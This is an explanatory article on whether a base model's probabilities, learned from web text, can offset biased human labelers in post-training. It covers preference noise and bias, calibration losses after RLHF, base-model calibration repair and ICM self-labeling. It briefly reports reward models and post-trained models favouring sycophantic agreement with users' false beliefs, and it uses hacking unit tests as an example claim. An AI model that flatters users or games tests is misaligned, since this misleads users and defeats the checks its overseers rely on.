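# Whether a base model's consensus from internet text can correct biased human labelers

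## Base models, labelers and the two kinds of error

Developers build a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In the first, called **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. Everything after that is **post-training**, in which developers adjust the model so that it follows instructions and gives answers people want. Much of the guidance for this second stage comes from people who judge the model's outputs. The finished model therefore learns both from the vast number of people who wrote the pretraining text, mostly with no thought of teaching a machine, and from a much smaller group who follow a company's instructions. These two groups sometimes disagree, and people who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend) argue over whether what the model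 learns from the first group can correct the mistakes of the second.

### From web text to a base model

In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and the habits of different kinds of writer, since the same sentence will continue differently in a physics textbook and on a football forum.

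Pretraining produces a **base model**, which nobody has yet adjusted to follow instructions or please raters. It only continues text, so given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper. But its probabilities still amount to something like a view. For example, after the words "The capital of Australia is", a base model might give "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 10% (the figures are invented). The **base model's prior** is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers before any labels are used. In practice, "consensus from internet text" means this prior.

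These probabilities describe text, and only indirectly the world. If most pages on a topic repeat a mistake, a model that predicts those pages perfectly will repeat it too. On factual questions, we can check the model's **calibration**, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, the claims it holds at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

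### How labelers change the model

A **labeler** is a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge model outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Labeler pools range from a few dozen people to several thousand. Google's contractors employ thousands, according to a Guardian report reproduced on Antonio Casilli's site in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Companies often buy the work through vendors. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and vendor first agree on a long instruction document that covers corner cases and priorities. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

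Post-training often begins with **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, in which the model imitates example answers. Next comes **preference data**, a collection of judgments about which of two or more answers is better. Developers use it to train a **reward model**, a second model that scores answers as the labelers would. In the usual setup, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe, the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

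$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scoring response is 73% with a gap of one point and 88% with a gap of two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so if labelers share a quirk, the reward model fits their choices best by learning it.

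**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains on the preference data without a separate reward model. With either method, another AI model can replace the human labelers. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much the latest systems rely on human judgments and how much on AI judgments.

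RLHF usually includes a **KL penalty**, which penalizes the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is the most direct way for the base model to limit the labelers' influence. The limit doesn't come entirely from the base model, though, because the starting model has often been through SFT and already reflects some human choices.

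### The hope and the doubt

A few hundred labelers who share a culture, an employer and an instruction sheet may well share a bias. In March 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the bias of human raters was the one that made him most nervous, according to course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026). The base model has learned from text by far more people, who disagree about nearly everything, and the hope is that this broader source will limit the labelers' bias.

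A base model's consensus could limit the effect of labelers' bias. Shapira and colleagues show that if the starting model gives nearly all its probability to answers that correct a user's false belief, a reward that favors agreement has very little to amplify, and the model barely shifts. For the same reason, if the starting model were confidently wrong, a reward that favors the correct answer would barely shift it.

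A base model's consensus may not correct biased labelers, because web text is also skewed by who writes it, when they write it, and what opinions they hold. Adding more authors doesn't remove a bias they all share. Whether the consensus has any authority over labelers, even where it is right, is a separate question.

### Label noise and labeler bias

Both sides need to distinguish label noise from labeler bias. **Label noise** is error that varies randomly between labelers, so averaging many judgments reduces it. **Labeler bias** is an error or lean that labelers share, so adding more labelers of the same kind does not remove it.

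Suppose each labeler's rating equals the true value, plus a shared bias $b$, plus a personal random error of typical size $\sigma$. The average of $n$ labelers then misses the true value by $b$, give or take about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 20$ on a 100-point scale, going from 4 labelers to 400 cuts the random part from 10 points to 1 but leaves $b$ unchanged. If anything, a reward model trained on the larger dataset learns the bias more precisely.

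Real data rarely separate the two kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, are noisy. A flagged label could reflect carelessness, a shared bias or an honest difference of taste. The paper also notes that disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, which would not happen if errors were spread evenly at random.

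Comparing two groups of labelers looks like a cleaner test. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two screened experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of them, and on 9.2% they named opposite winners. It is tempting to read this as two biases in collision. With only two people per group, though, chance can do a lot: raters choosing between two answers who each erred independently about 18% of the time would produce roughly the same share of opposite winners with no shared lean at all. And when Jha used the labels to rank six AI models, both groups gave the same ranking, as one would expect if much of the disagreement cancels out. (He also calculates that a ranking of twenty models would almost certainly change.)

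Labelers can also share errors without sharing an opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions change a labeler's state during a session, which then shifts the labels. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members would err in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not help.

### Three measured leans

Some biases show up clearly enough to put a number on.

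Formatting is the clearest example of labeler bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular collection of reward-model training data. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were presumably better answers, so bias may not explain the whole gap from 50%. For technical jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. Yet on pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in jargon, reward models trained on the full collection disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, so a slight preference in the labels does not guarantee that the reward model's preference will also be slight.

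Another possible bias is toward agreeing with the user, which the field calls sycophancy when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of a pair, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The margin was +10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and +1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from labelers in five countries. Much of this is harmless, since agreeing with a correct claim is good behavior. The more revealing cases are moral or interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, where the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So labelers don't seem to share a fixed taste for flattery. Their preference for agreement depends on who they are, what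 they see and what they are asked to do.

Labelers' bias can reach the reward model. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user hinted at a false belief. Each question came with 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

The third case is PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the same person often gave dissimilar scores to similar prompts. One labeler gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

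The inconsistent labelers also tended to be more permissive. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent labelers flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those labelers would have left the averages about the same.

Consistent labelers are not necessarily right. A labeler who gives everything 100 is consistent, and on a scale with a ceiling, people who rate near the top have less room to contradict themselves, which could account for part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of labelers shifts the ratings in a particular direction, but they leave open whether filtering labelers would produce a better reward model.

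### Combining two skewed sources

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 50, and the labelers' answers average 80 once their noise cancels out. Suppose also that training takes the plain average of the labelers' answer and the base model's.

| Base model says | Labelers say | Average | Error of base model | Error of labelers | Error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 70 | +10 | +30 | +20 |
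| 30 | 80 | 55 | −20 | +30 | +5 |
| 45 | 80 | 62.5 | −5 | +30 | +12.5 |

In the first row, the average is more accurate than the labelers but less accurate than the base model alone. In the second row, the base model is less accurate than in the first, but the average is much better because the two errors point in opposite directions and largely cancel. The direction of each error therefore matters as much as its size. The third row shows that opposite directions are not always enough. A plain average beats both sources only when the errors oppose each other and the larger is less than three times the smaller.

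Unequal weights could do better. In the second row, putting 40% of the weight on the labelers and 60% on the base model gives exactly 50, but finding those weights requires already knowing the answer. Real RLHF does not average numbers like this, because the KL penalty acts on whole sets of probabilities. It does still compromise between the two sources, so if both err in the same direction, the result will too.

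There is evidence that human raters sometimes favor text that a base model rates as likely. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Helpfulness ratings still rose with the probability a base model assigned to the text, with weights of 0.57 and 0.65 for the two base models tested. More probable text may simply be clearer, so perhaps not all of this is bias. But a base model cannot correct any part that is only a preference for familiar text, because it also rates familiar text as likely.

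The sources are also less separate than the arithmetic assumes, because labelers usually choose among answers that a model wrote. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 leading models. In 60–80% of cases, no answer in the set leaned toward traditional values, or none leaned toward values of economic and physical security. A labeler who wanted a religious reply to a message about grief may not have had one to choose. The labels then carry the model's skew as well as the labeler's, and hiring a broader group of labelers corrects only part of that combined skew.

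### Questions to put to each case

Whether deferring to the base model helps will therefore vary from case to case, and three questions do most of the sorting.

- **Is there a fact to be right about?** The table took 50 as given. For a capital city somebody can look up the answer. For the harmfulness of a joke there may be no 50 to find, and the nearest substitute is what some public thinks, which means first deciding which public.
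- **Do the two sources err in the same direction?** If they do, mixing them can at best land between the two. Agreement between labelers and base model is then weak evidence that either is right.
- **Whose judgment does the base model replace?** Labels mix the labelers' own habits with the rules their employer wrote. Pulling a model back toward web text might undo a thoughtless fondness for lists, or it might undo a deliberate policy on reactor sabotage. Either way, the people whose judgment takes over are web authors whom nobody selected for the task.

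## Confidence on factual questions before and after post-training

Anyone with an answer key can check whether the base model or the post-trained model comes closer to the truth on factual questions. Post-training usually improves a model's accuracy but worsens its calibration.

### Confidence as a share of samples

Free-text answers don't come with a confidence score, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated one by asking the model each question 50 times. They sampled the answers at random according to the model's own probabilities, then grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The largest group is the model's answer, and its share of the 50 samples is the confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean "Canberra", the model's answer is Canberra and its confidence in that answer is 70%.

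The usual way to score a set of such confidences is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the questions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ questions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of this measure.

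They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test factual knowledge, and SimpleQA's makers deliberately chose hard questions. The other two test mathematics, with grade-school word problems in GSM8K and mostly competition problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four, as long as they answered straight away in a word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference. A small model gets far more questions wrong, but its samples also vary more, so its confidence is lower too.

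The post-trained versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The researchers could compare the stages directly for one family, Mistral 7B, using the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

Results on multiple-choice questions are similar, and measuring them requires no sampling because the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D serve as confidences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

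| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average, and the chat format (the markers that divide a conversation into turns) accounted for only 2.7 of those points.

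The base model's advantage is in its probabilities, and much less in the confidence it writes out. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a percentage, the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for base models and were higher for post-trained models, at 0.41 to 0.71. The post-trained models also gave percentages about 18 points higher, on average, when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

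### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues trace its calibration to the pretraining loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For each piece of text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% on its favorite answer, while the text goes on to give that answer only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this choice averages

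$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on those questions, the figure would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

The loss falls by 0.023 per question without the model learning any new facts. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss just by adjusting its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, move it to 60%" would lower its loss.

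The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It depends on pretraining finding the reductions that are easy to learn, which seems plausible given how much computing power goes into finding them. It also depends on when this particular reduction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to start adjusting at the first token. To do that, it needs some ability to predict how its answers would divide before it has written anything. This is fairly easy for a question about a capital city, but in a long mathematics problem the model usually can't predict which answer it will reach.

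The researchers tested this by training a small add-on for five Qwen2.5 base models to immediately give the spread of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on succeeded. Most failures came from runs in which the model reasoned step by step.

Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. Their most common final answer was almost always right, but it might appear in only, say, half of the samples, because different lines of reasoning led to different answers.

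The argument can extend to SFT, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not to RLHF or DPO. The 60% in the calculation is how often the text gives that answer, not how likely the answer is to be true.

### The high errors in mathematics

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They report calibration errors above 0.3 for every "base" model they tested on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition.

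The overconfidence Ma and colleagues found is better explained by their choice of models than by step-by-step reasoning, since base models that reasoned this way were underconfident in the earlier experiments. Their models are not base models in the sense used here, because they use "base" to mean the starting point for their own further training. The models they name include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with its "thinking" mode switched off, both of which their developers had already post-trained. Nakkiran and colleagues also found post-trained models overconfident when they reasoned through competition-level problems, so the two papers agree on the closest matching condition.

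Reasoning may still add to the error. Ma and colleagues report no runs in which the models answered immediately, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of post-training. They also measured confidence differently, using either token probabilities or a number the model stated. The error depended heavily on which measure they used. For Qwen3-8B on the 2023 AMC problems, it was 0.204 with token probabilities and 0.370 with stated numbers. The error varied even more with difficulty. With token probabilities, the same model's error was 0.075 on MATH-500, where it got 85% right, and 0.486 on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition where it got 20% right.

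### Overconfidence without biased labelers

Post-training can make a model more overconfident even without human labelers, so worse calibration after post-training does not by itself show that labelers' bias is to blame. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using an automatic checker that rewarded correct final answers. During training, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, which lowered the overall calibration error from 0.311 to 0.248. But where confidence exceeded accuracy, the gap between them widened from 0.312 to 0.362.

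The reward explains why. If an answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right 40% of the time, a model that splits its answers 60/40 gets an average reward of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.60, so varying answers to reflect uncertainty lowers the reward.

Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting confidence. Would the penalty have saved it? Only partly. Take the same 60/40 questions, and suppose that the base model is perfectly calibrated, that the labelers always choose the correct answer, and that neither the language model nor the reward model can tell which questions are the exceptions. Under the standard preference formula, the reward model fits the labels best with a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$,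 the ideal result of RLHF is to multiply the model's starting odds by $e^{0.405/\beta}$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{0.405/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, confidence in the first answer rises from 60% to 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weaker penalty, it rises to 99%. DPO has the same target. Confidence rises even though nobody in this example is biased or makes a mistake, because the base model's 60% already reflected the evidence for the first answer and the reward counts it again.

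Comparisons across training stages suggest that the post-training method affects calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration error of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The error was 14.9 points after SFT, 25.1 after SFT and DPO, and 25.2 after a further round of training against an automatic checker. The SFT figure fits slightly poorly with the loss argument, which gives no reason to expect SFT to harm calibration. One possible explanation is that the argument only covers questions resembling the training text, and the example answers used for SFT may look nothing like a medical exam.

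Labelers could still be responsible for some of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. If that happens because labelers like a confident tone, it is labeler bias, but it is unclear how much of the overconfidence it causes. The calibration results support trusting the base model's confidence over the post-trained model's. They don't show that the base model's opinions are better or that the labelers' opinions are worse.

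### Repairing a post-trained model with its base model

If the base model's confidence is more accurate, developers may be able to restore it after post-training. The simplest tool is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. A $\tau$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For example, $\tau = 2$ changes probabilities of 95% and 5% to about 81% and 19%. Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so the model's answer doesn't change.

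Developers normally choose $\tau$ using questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead chose it by matching the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's, which requires no answer key. Their first attempt left the post-trained model underconfident. When the two models prefer different answers, the base model's confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to how confident the post-trained model should be. If the base model gives less than 25% to the post-trained model's choice on a four-option question, the best match for that question is an infinite $\tau$. Luo and colleagues therefore dropped every question on which the two models disagreed, and they call the resulting method disagreement-aware confidence alignment.

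Using a base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence works well on multiple-choice tests. Averaged over the MMLU subjects, the calibration error of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B fell from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly better than the 9.7 that ordinary temperature scaling achieved with the small labeled sets available. The base model doesn't have to be the one the post-trained model was built from. OpenAI has not released the base model of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B and cut GPT-4o's error on MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0 points. Of the three base models they tried, the best calibrated one reduced the error most.

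The repair uses the base model's confidence but keeps the post-trained model's answers, and the MMLU results suggest that this is the right choice. When the two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from questions on which they disagree. Post-training raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 8.7 points, which means that for every 100 questions, there were about nine more where only the post-trained model was right than where only the base model was. Using the base model's answers would have lost that gain. These disagreements are also the questions that matter for whether a base model can correct its labelers, but the repair skips them.

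*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) makes the more practical objection that discarding those questions wastes data. It adds a second step that compares how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer. *SupportCal* (2026) keeps the single temperature but uses pretrained reference models to set each question's weight.

On free-form questions, the gains are less even. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fed the post-trained model's response to the base model and used the average probability the base model gave the response's tokens as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, this cut the error from 0.173 to 0.031. On three other question sets, the error fell by roughly half but stayed between 0.19 and 0.30. Temperature scaling using human-checked answers worked better on those three sets, reducing the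 error to between 0.05 and 0.09.

The approach works poorly with models trained to reason at length. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried it on five Qwen3 models and got average errors of 0.22 to 0.66, depending on the model and on whether they included the reasoning. When they used the base models' probabilities for the full responses, a correct response got higher confidence than an incorrect one only 34% to 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A base model may find long chains of reasoning unfamiliar, so that its probabilities reflect style more than correctness.

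Agreement among 100 of the reasoning model's own samples did much better, with errors of 0.08 to 0.14. (WebQuestions was an exception: there the base model's error was 0.14 and the samples' was 0.20.)

It is hard to say how far this applies to the leading commercial models, because their developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

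### Shared errors behind a good average

Even perfect calibration leaves room for a shared error. Imagine 100 answers that a model holds at 80%, of which 80 are right. The calibration error is zero. The 20 wrong answers could be unrelated slips, or they could all repeat one popular misconception:

| Questions | Confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on other topics | 80% | 80 of 80 | 20 points too low |
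| 20 on the misconception | 80% | 0 of 20 | 80 points too high |
| All 100 | 80% | 80 of 100 | 0 |

The two gaps cancel in the total. Sampling more answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, since about 40 of every 50 samples would repeat the misconception. If labelers had taught the model the right answer on those 20 questions, pulling it back toward this well-calibrated base model would restore the misconception. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note a more extreme case, in which a model can push its ECE toward zero just by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

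Pretraining would not remove the two gaps separately, even if the model could recognize the topic and use a different confidence for each one, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text. If four pages in five repeat the misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving it a probability of 80%, and further pretraining on the same text would not correct this.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, tests for this kind of failure with questions that invite false answers many people believe. Models of the time were much less truthful than humans, and the authors called the failures "imitative falsehoods", meaning that the models were copying what people write. Larger models tended to be less truthful, as *HalluLens* (2025) recounts in its review of the test. That makes sense if a larger model is better at predicting text and the text is wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans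 thought scaling up was unlikely to solve the problem.

The result describes the models of 2021, not current ones. TruthfulQA has since become one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy, and researchers have also used it to evaluate training without human labels. Its questions and answers have been online for five years, so a recent base model has quite possibly seen them in pretraining, which makes a high score hard to interpret. The underlying problem still exists in theory, though. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect their calibration result to fail on TruthfulQA, because common misconceptions fall outside the conditions their argument requires.

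Luo and colleagues achieved good calibration by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, treating the probability of "yes" as its confidence, and rescaling that confidence using a base model. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, calibration error fell from 31.0 to 5.2 points. The method rescales only the model's confidence in answers it has already written, so it left every false answer unchanged.

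## Training on the base model's own labels instead of human ones

Some researchers use the base model to supply the labels, not just to rescale confidence, so post-training needs no human judgments of individual answers. Labelers who share a bias then cannot pass it on through their labels, but they also cannot correct the base model's mistakes.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced **Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)**, a method for training on a base model's own labels. They worried mainly that future models will do work too difficult for people to judge, but ICM is also a test of whether a base model can replace fallible labelers.

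ICM starts with a list of unlabeled claims, each true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". When Wen and colleagues asked the base model about one claim at a time, its accuracy was only about 48% to 60% on the three main tests. ICM instead looks for a whole set of labels that fit together.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

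The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the base model can guess each label from all the others. For each claim $x_i$, the researchers put the other claims and their labels into the prompt, then read off the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole set $D$:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labeled claims})$$

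The highest possible value is 0, which would mean the model was certain of every label. A set scores well if its labels follow one rule the model can infer from the examples.

Unfortunately, "label everything True" is also an easy rule to pick up. ICM therefore subtracts a count of logical contradictions, $I(D)$. The researchers used only very simple logic: two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be correct, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

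$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues started with $\alpha = 50$ and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
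4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means making them pass without fixing the code. The table shows scores for four ways of labeling these claims. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each applies to all four labels in its row.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
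|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The sensible set scores much higher than the other consistent sets, but labeling everything True scores higher still. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, while $\alpha$ multiplies even a small gain in predictability by 50. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

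Reversing every sensible label also produces a consistent set, which follows the single rule that dishonesty is harmless. This set scores lower only because that rule is less natural to the base model. The score doesn't compare the labels with anything outside the model, so if pretraining had made the reversed rule more natural, the reversed set would have scored higher.

### Searching for the best set

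With 2,048 claims there are $2^{2048}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to check. ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabeled claims with a logical link to labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
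4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U(D)$. If it lowers $U(D)$ by $d$ points, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At $T = 10$, the search accepts a 10-point loss 37% of the time, and at $T = 2$ less than 1% of the time. Accepting some losses early helps it escape sets of labels that no single change would improve. Since the search can return to earlier labels, bad initial labels do limited damage. In a test on TruthfulQA, starting with only wrong labels caused a moderate drop in accuracy.

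The researchers then use the finished labels as they would human ones, either as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the base model.

### Results and attempts to reproduce them

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from different sources and measured how often each model's verdicts matched the answer key:

| Test | Labels from the answer key | Labels from people | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
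|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, training on ICM's labels worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. On Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests with two responses to each, it worked better than training on human labels.

The TruthfulQA figure is the most surprising, given the test's focus on popular misconceptions, but some of the success may come from a leak. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency rule for this test forced two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their labels matched in the answer key. If a question has three conflicting answers, all wrong, the rule allows only "all True" or "all False", and since the answers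 conflict, "all False" is an easy choice. The leak can't explain everything, because Wen and colleagues got only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA when they dropped the consistency rule. But the base model's pretraining data may also have included the answers, so 90.9% is weak evidence that the model can recognize widespread errors.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labeling 256 examples. They confirmed with the original team that they had used the same settings. Stopping the search at the peak would have avoided the collapse, but identifying the peak requires the correct labels.

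Much simpler methods came close to ICM's published results. On Alpaca and GSM8K, asking the base model about each claim separately, removing the contradictions and fine-tuning on what remained worked nearly as well. Another simple method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the prompt for the next. A researcher mentoring the follow-up work wrote in the comments on Anthropic's original announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, that he had become more skeptical that mutual predictability explained ICM's success. If simple methods work nearly as well, ICM's more complex procedure adds little, and most of its performance must come from the base model's own judgments.

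The comparison also depends on how many labels there are. Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples per test. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca, which are more than ten times larger, reference labels added about 10 points of accuracy. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. (They didn't try ICM at that size, because its cost grows with the square of the number of examples.)

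### What the Alpaca answer key can show

In Alpaca, the "correct" label for each of the 933 test comparisons is the majority verdict of four human labelers, while each human label in the training set came from just one. The results therefore don't show that the base model judged helpfulness better than people did.

One person's label is very noisy here. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected human preferences on Alpaca's requests and found that annotators agreed with each other only about 66% of the time. A method could therefore beat the human training labels just by avoiding this noise, without being any less biased.

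Suppose the labelers favor one answer in every comparison, and each independently picks it 75% of the time. Any two would then agree about 63% of the time, which is close to the real agreement rate. A majority vote of four labelers, with ties broken at random, would pick the favored answer 84% of the time.

That is an improvement if the group's favorite is the better answer. But if the group favors the worse answer because it is a list, a single label is wrong 75% of the time and the answer key is wrong 84% of the time. Taking a majority removes some noise but makes the shared bias stronger. A model that ignored the list format and chose the better answer would be marked wrong on most of these comparisons.

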